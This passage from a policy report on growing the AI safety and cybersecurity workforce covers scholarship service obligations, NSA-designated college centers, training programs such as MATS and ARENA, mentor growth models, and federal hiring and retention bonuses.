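A narrow list of employers also makes a hiring freeze more damaging. Suppose a program has 40 graduates a year, and each year there are 15 suitable openings in government, 15 at nonprofits and universities, and 30 at AI companies. The next year, governments stop hiring and nothing else changes.

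| Employers that count | Placed in a normal year | Placed in a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 15 | 0 |
| Government, nonprofits and universities | 30 | 15 |
| All of these and AI companies | 40 | 40 |

If jobs at companies count as service, a charity might pay for something that would have happened without it, because companies can afford to train people and would probably have hired some of these graduates anyway. A graduate who joins a company's safety team might also move to building more capable models a few months later.

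Approving each job by its tasks would deal with the second problem. Protecting a model's parameters or testing a model for dangerous abilities would qualify at any employer, but improving a shopping chatbot would not. A graduate who changed jobs would need approval again. These reviews take staff time, but OPM already reviews job offers for several hundred scholars a year, and an AI safety program would be much smaller. To deal with the first problem, the funder could require a company that hires a scholar to refund part of the scholarship. The funder would still pay the full cost for graduates who join a nonprofit or a government institute.

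CyberCorps has already moved some way in this direction by counting work at MITRE toward its service requirement. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers and has hired 355 CyberCorps scholars. CyberCorps's university leaders told CSET they would also like the government to judge the program by more than whether every scholar takes a federal job.

### Who pays when nobody is hiring

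CyberCorps puts the risk of a hiring freeze on its scholars, who have no influence over federal budgets. If 5 percent of scholars fail to find a qualifying job in a normal year and each owes $149,000, the expected loss per scholar is about $7,400. If a freeze raises the share to 40 percent, the expected loss is about $60,000. Scholars can't insure one another against this, because a freeze affects them all at once.

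The main argument for making students bear the risk is that they would otherwise have less reason to look for a job. Some might take the free degree, apply for a few posts they didn't want, and leave for industry. This is a fair concern, so relief should depend on something scholars can't control. For example, the contract could stop the 18-month clock for everyone whenever approved employers advertise fewer than three suitable jobs for every two graduates. If the clock stayed stopped for two years, the funder would cancel the debt of anyone who had kept applying.

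Such a promise would cost the funder less than it may seem. The university has already spent the money by the time a graduate looks for work, so the funder gives up only the repayments it might have collected. Fewer than 5 percent of CyberCorps scholars have had to repay. There is also a precedent for leniency, since NSF lists 38 of the first 357 graduates, from the 2001 to 2003 intakes, as released from their obligations. NSF doesn't give the reasons, but the program continued.

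The students' proposal to award a scholarship only when a job exists would remove most of the risk, but it would also limit the intake to the number of posts employers would commit to two years ahead. A federal agency can perhaps commit that early, but a charity with 12 staff and one year of funding can't. A fallback job would be a more practical guarantee for AI safety. If a graduate had no offer after a year, the university would hire them as a researcher for a year under an experienced supervisor, and that year would count as service. The 27 universities that took on their own scholars in the summer of 2025 did something similar on a smaller scale.

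Graduates also can't always control when a job starts. University leaders asked the government to address long waits for security clearances, which use up part of the 18 months. The government could pause that period while a graduate with a job offer waits for a clearance.

### How large the debt should be

A Michigan Tech scholar who never served would owe about $149,000, close to the $150,000 the Indiana student feared, assuming the debt covers everything except the university's own costs. With interest at an assumed 7 percent, not compounded, the scholar would owe about $180,000 by the end of the 18 months.

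This debt is meant to stop graduates from leaving for better-paid work, but it does so only up to a point. Ignoring taxes and the value of the experience, a graduate gains by breaking the agreement when

(industry salary − government salary) × years of service > debt

A graduate who must either serve two years at a government salary of $87,500 or repay $180,000 gains from taking any industry job that pays more than $177,500 a year. Leading AI companies pay their researchers more than that, and an employer keen to hire someone could pay off the debt as a signing bonus. The debt therefore keeps graduates with moderate offers in government, has little effect on those with the best offers, and is worst for those with no job offer at all.

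Raising the debt would keep more scholars in government service but put off strong applicants, who have other ways to pay for a degree. It would also hurt scholars even more during a hiring freeze. Tying repayments to income seems better. A scholar who left early might pay 25 percent of income above $60,000 until the debt was clear. Someone without a job would pay nothing, and someone earning $200,000 would pay $35,000 a year and clear $149,000 in a little over four years. Interest could start when the scholar breaks the agreement rather than on the day of the award, so that those who honestly search for a government job for 18 months don't owe more because of the search.

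A funder could instead let students borrow normally, then repay half of a student's loan after each of two years in an approved job. The money would go only to people who serve, and if a hiring freeze kept students out of approved jobs, the funder could spend it on something else. But students would still risk having to repay the loan themselves, and people nervous about borrowing might not apply.

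### Degree level and citizenship

Between 2018 and 2025, about 55 percent of CyberCorps graduates earned master's degrees and 40 percent bachelor's degrees. That level of training suits network defense and would probably suit AI security, but alignment research often requires more. University leaders also want room for more doctoral students in CyberCorps, but support ends after three years, and most American doctorates take longer.

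A year of funding buys a year of service at every level of study, so a funder can get a more experienced person for the same money by paying for the last year of a doctorate. That person would also be available sooner, because a doctoral student funded for the 2027–28 academic year could start work in 2028, whereas someone starting a two-year master's degree at the same time would finish in 2029.

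The disadvantage of funding the final year of a doctorate is that students have usually chosen a career by then. Suppose six in ten such students would have joined the field without the money. Ten one-year scholarships would cost about $864,000 and add four people, or $216,000 for each one added. Ten two-year master's scholarships would cost about $1.73 million. If only two of those ten students would have joined anyway, the scholarships would add eight people, also at $216,000 each. The better choice depends on what share of students each type of scholarship persuades to join, which a funder could estimate by asking applicants who narrowly missed out what they did next.

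CyberCorps excludes international students, which makes sense when most of the jobs need a security clearance. An AI safety scholarship for work in defense or intelligence agencies would need the same rule. For alignment research at universities and nonprofits, the rule would shut out many good candidates for no obvious benefit.

Opening the program to foreigners brings back the problem of who bears the risk, because graduates can't control whether they get a work visa any more than they can control a hiring freeze. The funder could count work for approved employers in other countries, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, toward the service requirement, though government institutes may have their own nationality rules. Collecting a debt from someone who has moved abroad is slow and expensive, so the funder would probably recover less from foreign scholars who break the agreement.

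## Building training capacity

Scholarships pay for students' places, but colleges can offer those places only if they have enough teachers. Few CyberCorps graduates go on to teach. The US government has mostly tried to expand cybersecurity teaching by setting standards for existing colleges and training their staff. AI safety organizations have mostly built their own courses outside universities, and they are short of researchers experienced enough to supervise beginners.

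### How a college becomes a center

The NSA began naming National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity in 1999, originally to supply the intelligence agencies with staff. A center is usually an ordinary college with an approved cybersecurity program. The scheme started with seven colleges and had more than 480 by 2024, according to the National Centers of Academic Excellence's *Program Book 2024*. Most hold the cyber defense designation. NSA's *National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity* also describes a designation for research universities and a more technical one for cyber operations.

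NSA's *Designation/Re-designation Requirements and Application Process For CAE-Cyber Defense (CAE-CD)* (2025) sets out the current rules. A college first submits one program of study, such as a two-year degree in network security. It must show which course covers each required knowledge unit, who teaches it, and how the college checks and improves the program. After reviewers validate the program, the college can apply for the designation. The designation requires regional accreditation, a campus cybersecurity center, a sound plan for protecting the college's own systems, training for its teachers, and agreements that let students transfer credits.

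The reviewers come from the NSA and from colleges that already hold the designation. Other colleges also help applicants prepare. An applicant more than a year from being ready to apply gets an adviser and workshops, and one that is closer gets a mentor, according to CAE Community's *The National CAE in Cybersecurity Program*. A college can't open the application form until it has been through mentoring. The NSA provides only one mentor per college, so the first staff member to take a program through the process is expected to mentor colleagues who submit other programs. The number of people who understand the process can therefore grow with the number of colleges.

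The designation lets a college compete for certain grants but doesn't guarantee money. It also counts as evidence of a strong program when a university applies to join CyberCorps. Crawford (2024), in *The Core of Federal Cyber Talent*, found that about 75 percent of CyberCorps institutions were designated centers. In return, a center files annual reports and attends meetings. A college that misses an application deadline by 15 days goes on probation and can't apply for the program's grants.

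### What the designation says about graduates

The best evidence on the centers' output comes from *Building the Cybersecurity Workforce Pipeline* (Koslosky, Crawford and Abdulla, 2023), which compares the 365 colleges that held a designation in January 2022 with all other American colleges. In 2020 the centers awarded 50 percent of bachelor's degrees in cybersecurity and related fields, but only 40 percent of all bachelor's degrees. A bachelor's degree from a center was therefore about one and a half times as likely to be in one of these fields as one from another college.

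The centers also grew faster between 2010 and 2020. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

| Bachelor's degrees awarded per year | Centers | Other colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in cyber-related fields | 227% | 95% |
| Growth in all fields | 42% | 14% |
| Increase in the cyber share of all degrees | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |

Some of the centers' lead in cybersecurity reflects their faster growth in every subject. A gap remains after allowing for that, but the designation may not have caused it, because colleges already investing in cybersecurity are the most likely to apply. The count also includes degrees awarded before a college was designated. Western Governors University, for example, awarded about 13,000 cyber-related degrees and certificates between 2010 and 2020 but received its designation only in 2020. Koslosky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't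 separate the designation's effect from the college's.

None of these figures measures how good the graduates are. The closest evidence is about CyberCorps graduates, most of whom attended centers. In surveys for a 2025 evaluation, 72 percent of supervisors told NSF that these graduates were better employees than others in similar positions. But universities choose CyberCorps scholars on merit, so the scholars may have been stronger students to begin with. Some top universities don't seek the designation because they already have good teachers and a reputation and consider the paperwork a poor use of time, so an employer would be wrong to treat its absence as a bad sign.

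Newsroom America's *George Mason University Named Regional Cybersecurity Education Hub* (2026) reports that George Mason has joined six other institutions in a national center that will study the program's effect on the workforce and the economy. The center's stated aim is to "demonstrate" that effect as well as understand it, so a funder should look closely at how it chooses its comparison group.

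Colleges that already have a designation in cyber defense or cyber operations can apply for a new Cyber AI designation. This saves work for reviewers, who have already checked these colleges, but a university with a strong AI department and no approved security program would first have to earn one of the older designations.

### School camps and community colleges

The NSA and NSF started GenCyber in 2014 to pay for summer camps on cybersecurity for school pupils and teachers. In 2024, 76 institutions ran 74 camps for pupils, 29 for teachers and three for both, with about 1,900 participants, or 18 per camp. The program was suspended in 2025, which left colleges with trained instructors and lesson plans but no money for camps.

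The next call for proposals, for camps in summer 2027, came out on February 19, 2026, according to CAE Community's *GenCyber 2027* (2026). Only designated centers can apply. NSA's *GenCyber Grant Call for Proposals* offers up to $90,000 for a single camp, which must be free to participants and include at least 30 hours of teaching over five days. Missouri State University's *Growing the next generation of technology talent* (2026) reports an award of $89,868.98 for up to 30 pupils in August 2027. That is about $3,000 per place, or $100 per pupil per hour of teaching.

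The new version pays only for pupils. NSA's *GenCyber CFP FAQ's* confirms that there will be no teacher camps in 2027 and no outreach before or after the camps, although one of GenCyber's goals is to keep participants engaged throughout the year. If the aim is to build capacity, dropping the teachers was probably a mistake. If a $90,000 camp trained 20 teachers, and half of them taught a short unit to 50 pupils a year for four years, it would reach 2,000 pupils at $45 each. They would learn less than the 30 campers, but that may not matter much for an introduction. The NSA still funds some work with teachers. *FDU Faculty to Lead NSA-Funded NCAE-C Initiative Bringing AI and Cybersecurity Education* (Schipper, 2026) describes a project for both pupils and teachers.

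One funder has trained teachers at community colleges, which offer two-year degrees. Whatcom Community College in Washington State used CyberCorps money to design a mentoring program for colleges that wanted to become centers. The NSA adopted the program as a national model, and NSF credits it with a dramatic increase in the number of community colleges that qualified. Colleges are still joining, including Bristol Community College, which was designated in April 2026, according to the CAE Community.

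Whatcom now hosts a national training center that has 543 member institutions and has run 163 training events for 2,381 teachers. If a quarter of those teachers each taught the material to 40 students a year, it would reach almost 24,000 students annually. However, NSF reports how many teachers attended but not how many changed their courses.

Students can also enter CyberCorps from a community college. The program pays for their second year of community college and two years at a university. In the latest count, 24 community colleges took part. These students must finish a bachelor's degree, partly because many federal jobs require one. Crawford notes that people with more than a high school diploma but less than a bachelor's degree already make up 16 percent of the federal cyber workforce, so the degree requirement may be stricter than the work demands.

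### Retraining people who already have jobs

A short course for working adults should be a quicker way to add specialists. In 2019 the US government tried this with the Federal Cybersecurity Reskilling Academy, which gave federal employees from other fields about three months of training in network defense. More than 1,500 people applied for the first class, and about 30 got in.

Graduates had no guaranteed job. Federal pay grades depend partly on experience in the same kind of work, so an accountant or lawyer at a senior grade could usually become a junior analyst only by taking a large pay cut. The government does not appear to have published how many graduates changed jobs, but the pay rules make it likely that few did.

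Britain has run a similar program, Upskill in Cyber, with the SANS Institute, a security training company. The free 14-week course attracted more than 3,600 applicants for about 200 places in one round. Officials publicized the number of applicants, but the number of graduates who moved into security work is just as hard to find.

Both schemes admitted only a few percent of applicants, so they were not short of people willing to retrain. The American scheme would probably have done better with fewer places and a job attached to each one. Suppose the accountant earns $110,000 and would start as an analyst on $65,000. Covering the difference for two years would cost $90,000, about as much as one year of a CyberAICorps scholarship at Michigan Tech, and the analyst could start work after three months. A senior software engineer who wanted to move into alignment research at a nonprofit would also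 face a pay cut.

### The shortage of AI teachers

Hiring and keeping faculty was the main barrier to teaching more AI, but universities told NSF that developing courses and getting access to computing power were also significant problems. At the time, 118 American institutions offered 169 AI programs, from minors to doctorates. More than half of the programs were at the most research-intensive universities, which make up only 3.4 percent of institutions, so students at small state colleges and community colleges had few options.

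The shortage of AI teachers tends to sustain itself. Teaching AI at a university usually requires a doctorate, and people with AI doctorates can earn far more in industry. The federal government also recruits them, and about a fifth of its AI-focused openings are for new doctorates. NSF warned that the United States may not produce enough AI doctorates to fill future teaching posts. If universities lose teachers, they train fewer doctoral students, which makes the next round of hiring harder.

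Retraining existing faculty is quicker than producing new doctorates, and NSF is funding some of this retraining. George Washington University and the University of Hawaii planned a 2026 summer institute where cybersecurity teachers would build an AI module to use that fall. Another project aims to train about 1,000 teachers and 1,000 students at 470 institutions. The recent decline in computer science enrollment could help, since faculty with fewer students have time to learn a new subject, unless their university cuts their posts.

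It is less clear what else stops centers from teaching the material the NSA requires. In September 2026 the CAE Community invited program leaders to take an anonymous survey about teaching, curriculum and institutional barriers. The results could show whether a college mostly needs another teacher, a better syllabus or fewer administrative obstacles.

### How people train for AI safety

Few universities offer degrees in AI safety, so most newcomers learn through nonprofits and companies. Their programs differ mainly in how much time experts spend with each participant. The figures below come from the programs' own publications, mostly from 2025 and early 2026. The costs are rough estimates and leave out unpaid mentors' time.

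| Program | Length | Places | Estimated cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact (introductory courses) | About 30 hours, over one to six weeks | More than 5,000 people since 2022 | A few hundred dollars |
| ARENA (technical bootcamp) | Four to five weeks, full-time | About 30 per round | About $10,000 |
| SPAR (part-time mentored research) | Three months, remote | About 80 projects in fall 2025 | Probably under $2,000 |
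| MATS (full-time mentored research) | 10 to 12 weeks | 120 planned for summer 2026 | At least $27,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months, full-time | 10 to 15 in the first round, more since | About $125,000 |

BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, teaches beginners through free courses made up of readings and small online discussion groups. Discussion leaders need to know the readings well but don't have to be researchers, and many are former participants. BlueDot reports that about 1,000 of its alumni now work on making AI go well. That is close to McAleese's count of the entire AI safety field in 2025, so BlueDot is probably defining the work much more broadly.

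ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches people who can already program how to build and examine language models. Participants work through coding exercises in pairs in London, and the program pays for their travel and housing. Its reports rely heavily on end-of-course surveys, in which participants rate what they learned and describe their career plans. A few participants usually have a job in the field by then.

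SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs students and professionals with a mentor for a research project they do alongside their studies or job. Most participants are unpaid, so the program costs little to run. It is useful for finding out whether someone enjoys research before anyone pays them a salary to do it. There is less published evidence on what participants do afterwards than there is for the full-time programs.

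MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the largest of the full-time research programs. Participants in Berkeley and London work on a project under an experienced researcher, and some stay on for another six months or more. In 2025 each participant received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, housing, and office space, so the total cost per participant was well above $27,000. Fewer than one in ten applicants got a place in recent rounds. MATS reports that about 80 percent of its earlier alumni work in AI safety.

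AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paid each fellow $3,850 a week and provided about $15,000 a month for computing, a total of roughly $125,000 over four months. More than 80 percent of the first group produced a research paper. More than 40 percent later joined Anthropic, which uses the fellowship partly to evaluate potential hires.

These outcomes look much better than any reported for the cybersecurity retraining schemes. But programs that reject nine in ten applicants select people who might well have entered the field anyway, so their alumni figures are only limited evidence of the programs' effect.

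### Why mentors limit growth

An introductory course can expand quickly with more money, because last year's participants can lead this year's discussions. ARENA can likewise hire its recent graduates as teaching assistants. Mentored research can't grow this way, because mentors usually need several years of research experience before they can tell beginners which problems are worth attempting.

The number of mentors then changes from year to year as follows:

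mentors next year = mentors this year × (1 − share who leave) + trainees from three years earlier × share who become mentors

Suppose a field starts with 100 mentors. Each takes two trainees a year, one trainee in five becomes a mentor three years after starting, and 10 percent of mentors leave each year. No trainees become mentors in the first three years, so the number of mentors falls from 100 to 81. It then rises to about 138 in the fifth year and 311 in the tenth.

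Changing one assumption at a time shows where money might help.

| Change | Mentors in year 5 | Trainees in year 5 | Mentors in year 10 | Trainees in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 275 | 311 | 621 |
| Three trainees per mentor, with no loss of quality | 174 | 521 | 546 | 1,638 |
| Trainees become mentors after two years | 179 | 358 | 495 | 990 |
| 50 more mentors recruited at the start | 206 | 413 | 466 | 932 |
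| Four trainees per mentor, but only one in ten becomes a mentor | 138 | 550 | 311 | 1,242 |

Recruiting 50 experienced researchers from other fields has the largest effect on the number of mentors in year 5. A funder can also do it immediately, for example by paying a university to release professors who already study related problems. Giving each mentor a third trainee has a larger effect over ten years, but only if the trainees learn as much as before.

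If they don't, the outcome may resemble the last row, where twice as many people get some training but the extra trainees add nothing to the supply of mentors. That could still suit AI security, where employers need many people who can do established work without close supervision. It serves alignment poorly if the field mainly lacks people who can choose research questions.

By the same formula, if 10 percent of mentors leave each year, each mentor has to produce one new mentor every ten years to keep the number of mentors steady. If each mentor takes 1.2 trainees a year, at least one trainee in twelve would have to become a mentor, and more than that for the number to grow.

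MATS had 63 participants and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, or about three participants per mentor. For summer 2026, it planned for 120 participants and about 100 mentors, or about 1.2 participants per mentor. Most of the new mentors presumably have full-time jobs elsewhere and can spare only a few hours a week, so counting mentors overstates a program's capacity. Counting the hours they offer would be more accurate.

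Mentors' time costs money even when they volunteer. A mentor who spends five hours a week on each of two trainees for 12 weeks gives up 120 hours, or three working weeks. If the mentor costs their employer $300,000 a year, that time costs about $18,000, or $9,000 per trainee, which would add a third to the $27,000 that MATS provides each participant in stipend and computing. The employer also loses the research the mentor would have done, so an organization with urgent work may reasonably refuse to let its best people mentor.

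### Colleges and independent programs compared

Colleges train people much more slowly than independent bootcamps, which can add a topic to their next round. A student who began a two-year master's degree in fall 2026, under the first CyberAICorps awards, will graduate in 2028, nearly four years after experts finished the knowledge units for Security of AI. But ARENA and MATS are quick partly because their participants arrive with university degrees that took years to earn and that someone else paid for.

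The same difference also distorts cost comparisons. Michigan Tech's two-year scholarship costs about $173,000 per student, while MATS probably costs less than a third of that. If MATS had to take beginners and give them a master's degree first, most of its price advantage would disappear. A funder can get more for its money from the short program while there are still enough capable engineers and scientists to recruit, but once they run short, someone has to pay for degrees.

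Quality control also differs. The NSA reviews a college's curriculum and teachers before approval and again later, but it doesn't test the graduates. In mentored research, an expert watches a trainee work for months and can tell an employer what the trainee did well. This is better evidence about one person, but it depends on the employer knowing and trusting the mentor, which is easy in a field of about a thousand people. If the field grew to ten thousand, employers would get applications from graduates of programs they had never heard of, and some outside check on the programs would become worth the paperwork.

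College programs also continue when a grant ends. When Koslosky and colleagues studied the program of designated centers, Congress had not authorized it in law or funded it regularly, and its managers complained that they couldn't plan ahead. It grew anyway, because tuition and state budgets pay most of the teachers. A nonprofit that offers free courses has no such income, and losing a single donor could close it within a year. Funding a few permanent university posts in AI safety would be slow and expensive at first, but each professor could supervise doctoral students for decades, and some of those students would become mentors.

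## Hiring trained people and keeping them

A person who finishes a degree or a bootcamp still has to find an employer willing to hire a beginner, and in cybersecurity beginners' jobs are a shrinking share of the market. In the G7 countries, junior advertisements grew by 5.9 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, while senior ones grew by 65 percent. Infosecurity Magazine puts the rise for all cybersecurity roles at 9.5 percent. Unless advertisements with neither label fell, senior roles must have started from a small base, so the boom in senior hiring is probably less dramatic than it looks.

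The AI Workforce Consortium, the Cisco-led group of companies that produced these figures, partly blames employers for expecting too much of beginners, such as hands-on experience with AI agents. The work is also changing because AI systems now sort many of the alerts that new analysts used to sort, while the analysts check the results and judge the risk. A beginner can't easily learn to check that sorting without having done it.

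Employers also have a financial reason to leave training to someone else. Suppose a beginner costs an employer $60,000 in supervision and slow work in the first year, and afterwards produces $30,000 a year more than their salary. The employer breaks even only if the beginner stays for at least two more years. A competitor who hires the beginner after the first year gets a trained analyst without paying for the training. An employer that expects to lose its juniors therefore has little reason to hire them.

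### Apprenticeships

An apprenticeship pays beginners while they gain the experience that other employers demand. In July 2026 the Pentagon opened applications for a full-time, 12-month pilot. The Department of Defense's advertisement, *DoW Cyber Apprenticeship Program* (2026), did not require a degree, but applicants had to be adult US citizens who could get a security clearance. ("DoW" stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's preferred name.) Apprentices take online lessons and labs, work alongside a mentor, and earn an industry certificate, according to the Department of War's *Cyber Apprenticeship Program*. They train for jobs such as network defense analyst and incident responder.

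The Department of War (2026) counted more than 70,000 inquiries after a preview of its cyber apprenticeship program spread on social media in April. It planned to take applications until July 17 but closed the main advertisement on July 13, after receiving more than 15,000 applications (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon did not disclose how many apprentices it would hire, so outsiders cannot calculate the acceptance rate.

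The advertised pay was $22,584 a year, or a little under $11 an hour. A CyberAICorps undergraduate gets a larger stipend and free tuition. Dropping the degree requirement opens the program to people who couldn't afford college, but some of them won't be able to live on that salary near Washington, where several of the host agencies are. The department promises only that apprentices "may be eligible" for a permanent post. It lists better retention among the benefits to employers, though a first pilot can't have evidence of that.

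An earlier and much larger American drive ran from July to November 2022, when the White House and the Department of Labor held a 120-day "sprint" to persuade employers to start cybersecurity apprenticeships. They counted more than 7,000 apprentices hired, about 1,000 of them in the private sector. Most of the others came through a military scheme in which serving personnel log the hours they already work toward a civilian certificate. The certificate may help them find a job later, but enrolling doesn't add anyone to the workforce. The private apprentices were the more meaningful result, but CyberSeek counted more than 600 US job postings for each of them over the following year.

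The government does not appear to have published how many of the 7,000 apprentices finished. It couldn't have known in November 2022, because a registered apprenticeship usually takes at least 2,000 hours of work. Across all trades, well under half of registered American apprentices complete their programs. Some leave for a better job in the same field, so they stay in the workforce even though the program counts them as failures.

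Internships have a similar surplus of applicants. The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) cybersecurity internships grew from 52 places in 2022 to 85 in 2024. Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, told Congress that more than 1,000 people had applied in a single day and that the office had closed applications early (*Testimony of Eric Hysen*, 2024). Advertising apprenticeships more widely would not address the shortage of specialists, because there are already more applicants than places.

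### Operations centers that teach

Some universities give students experience by having them help staff a university-run security operations center, where analysts watch networks for intruders. Oregon State University's center, the Oregon Research and Teaching Security Operations Center, works like a teaching hospital. Its clients are small public bodies, such as towns and school districts, that can't afford their own analysts. Students watch the clients' networks and investigate alerts, while professional staff supervise them and handle the serious cases. Louisiana State University has helped set up student-staffed centers that protect colleges in its state.

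Students leave with work they can discuss in a job interview, such as how they decided that a strange login at a school was harmless. The client gets protection it wouldn't otherwise have, and if it would never have hired an analyst, the students aren't taking anyone's job.

The cost per student depends mostly on how many students each professional can supervise. Suppose a center employs two professionals at $150,000 each and pays 20 students $8,000 a year for part-time shifts. It costs $460,000 a year, or $23,000 per student, which is about what the Pentagon pays an apprentice in salary alone. If each professional could supervise only five students, the cost would be $38,000 per student. These figures leave out equipment and software. There is little published evidence on where students from these centers end up working.

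AI makes it harder to train beginners in these centers for the same reason that it reduces junior hiring. If software sorts the alerts, a center has to decide whether students should first sort them by hand for a few weeks. The consortium recommends lab exercises in which students audit AI agents' output, and a teaching center could do this with real alerts. For instance, a supervisor might ask students to review fifty alerts that the AI dismissed and find the two it got wrong.

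AI safety could copy this model more directly than it could copy apprenticeships. A university could run an evaluation center that tests AI systems for hospitals, courts and state agencies before they buy them. Students would run the tests, and an experienced evaluator would decide what to report. This would train people reasonably well in evaluation and AI security. It would help less with alignment research, because few outside clients have routine alignment work to hand over.

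### The talent system at Homeland Security

DHS tried to improve its hiring of security staff by replacing the standard federal rules. Normally, a federal agency advertises one vacancy, checks each résumé against the requirements of a pay grade, and offers a salary from a fixed table. *A Call to Action* (Chenok, Evans and colleagues, 2022), from a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises government, describes federal personnel processes as "antiquated". In 2014, Congress allowed DHS to set its own rules for security staff, and the resulting Cybersecurity Talent Management System opened in November 2021.

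Under the new system, people apply to the department instead of to a particular vacancy. Those who pass tests of their ability join a pool from which managers can hire. The department can also approach people who aren't looking for a job. Salaries reflect a person's skills and the market, and can reach the vice president's, which was $255,800 when the system opened. Hysen said that career paths in the system follow the NICE Framework, so the vocabulary of work roles did have a practical use here.

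Hiring was slow. ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* reports that the first hire took six months. The early counts in the table come from two Nextgov/FCW articles, *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022) and *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023), and the last count comes from Hysen's testimony.

| Date | Hired so far | For comparison |
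|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | About 4 | 150 offers planned by the end of September |
| End of September 2022 | 21 | The same 150 |
| April 2023 | About 80 | CISA alone had hired 516 people by all routes in the previous year |
| May 2024 | 189 | Nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies across the department |

Between April 2023 and May 2024, the department hired about eight people a month through the system. At that rate, it would have needed another 18 years to make the 2,000 hires it once expected. The department's inspector general later counted several hundred hires since 2021, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

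By mid-2024 nearly 25,000 people had applied, and more than 1,000 who had passed the assessment were waiting in the pool while the department had nearly 2,000 vacancies, so a shortage of applicants doesn't explain the unfilled posts. Hysen blamed the difficulty of building a new personnel system from nothing, and said that security clearances sometimes determined how quickly people could be hired. The tests may also have admitted people whose skills didn't match the open posts, or managers may have preferred the process they knew. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but each is a problem inside the employer.

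Hysen also reported a two-year retention rate of 94 percent, compared with 80 percent in the technology industry. This can't be a two-year rate in the ordinary sense, because only about four people had joined by August 2022. At most four could have completed two years when he testified in June 2024, and a group of four can't have a 94 percent retention rate. The figure is more likely the share of all hires who were still there, and more than half of those hires had joined within the previous 14 months. It is therefore weak evidence about the true two-year rate, which may turn out to be good.

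Higher pay in one department also makes it harder for others to compete for staff. Kiran Ahuja, then head of the Office of Personnel Management, complained that the Department of Homeland Security could outbid other agencies for the same people. When an analyst changes agencies for a higher salary, the government pays more for the same number of analysts. AI safety has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a well-funded institute hires five researchers away from a nonprofit, those hires don't add anyone to the field.

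Other parts of DHS have since adopted the system. In November 2025 the technology office of Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to use it more heavily, according to Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025). The office had received about 60,000 applications that year. Its acting head said AI had sorted a huge number of résumés in three or four days, with people checking the results, and had saved at least two years of work. AI sorting helps where reading applications is the bottleneck, but it can't complete background checks that require interviewing an applicant's former neighbors.

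In September 2026, CISA was preparing to bring in about 250 people to rebuild its core teams after losing many staff the year before, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. But they were still waiting for clearance, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. Some of them probably had other offers, and a private employer can let a new analyst start within weeks.

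Agencies could do much of this without a new system. In a December 2025 memo, *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* (Hinton, 2025), OPM reminded them of the flexibilities they already had for recruiting and retaining cyber and AI staff. Their need for a reminder suggests that a lack of legal permission was not the main obstacle.

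### Retention bonuses

CISA tried to keep its specialists by paying them extra. Its predecessor set up the Cybersecurity Retention Incentive in 2015 for a small number of people with rare skills who might leave for private companies. Eligible staff received a bonus of 10 percent of their salary as members of a group, or 20 to 25 percent as individuals, according to MeriTalk.

The department's inspector general audited the bonuses after a complaint to its hotline. CISA had paid out more than $138 million between 2020 and 2024, according to Smalley's *DHS inspector general*, but its personnel office had kept no records of who received what. The auditors identified $1.4 million in questionable back pay to 348 people. They also found 240 recipients whose jobs weren't directly related to cybersecurity, according to FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program*.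 Some worked on strategy or external affairs.

Geller's *CISA audit sparks debate about cybersecurity pay incentives* reported that some CISA staff thought the audit lacked context and feared it would give the administration an excuse to end the program. The dispute doesn't settle whether the bonuses worked. If 240 people shouldn't have received them, that wasted money, but the bonuses may still have kept specialists who did qualify. Without payment records, auditors couldn't compare departures among people who received a bonus with departures among those who didn't.

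The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Agency's Retention Incentive Program* similarly found that, without clearer goals and a documented way of evaluating success, the NSA couldn't tell whether the incentive payments were keeping key people.

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters who gets a retention bonus. An employer has a team of 100 people earning $120,000 each and offers 20 percent extra to eligible staff who stay for the year. In one version everyone is eligible, and in the other only the 20 people with the best outside prospects are. The bonus is assumed to halve departures in both cases.

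| | Everyone | The 20 most likely to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Would leave without a bonus | 12 | 8 |
| Leave despite the bonus | 6 | 4 |
| Total paid to those who stay | $2,256,000 | $384,000 |
| Cost per departure prevented | $376,000 | $96,000 |

Training a replacement through a CyberAICorps scholarship at Michigan Tech costs about $173,000. For one more specialist that year, the narrow bonus costs less than the scholarship, and the broad bonus costs more than twice as much as the scholarship. But a bonus has to be paid every year, unlike the scholarship. A narrow bonus also requires managers to guess who is about to leave. If they ask for proof, staff have a reason to collect outside offers, and some will accept them. CISA's broad payments may have been partly an attempt to avoid these problems.

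In late 2025 CISA decided to end the program. Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025) reported that it covered nearly half of the agency's staff. CISA planned to stop payments for non-cyber positions on April 4, 2026, and the rest by September 30, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA described the bonuses as a stopgap until the talent system was ready, and suggested that recipients might move into that system and earn about the same as a regular salary.

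Staff could not make that move directly. They would have had to apply and compete again for jobs they already held. More than 70 percent of CISA's Cybersecurity Division received the bonus. Someone with a $140,000 salary and the 25 percent rate would have lost $35,000 a year without it. CISA does not appear to have published how many staff moved or how many left. An employer that depends on bonuses should probably decide how they will end before it starts paying them.

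### Rotations

A cheaper way to keep people is to give them variety. In 2022 Congress created a program that let federal cyber staff work at another agency for six to twelve months and learn something new. They then had to return to their own agency for as long as they had been away.

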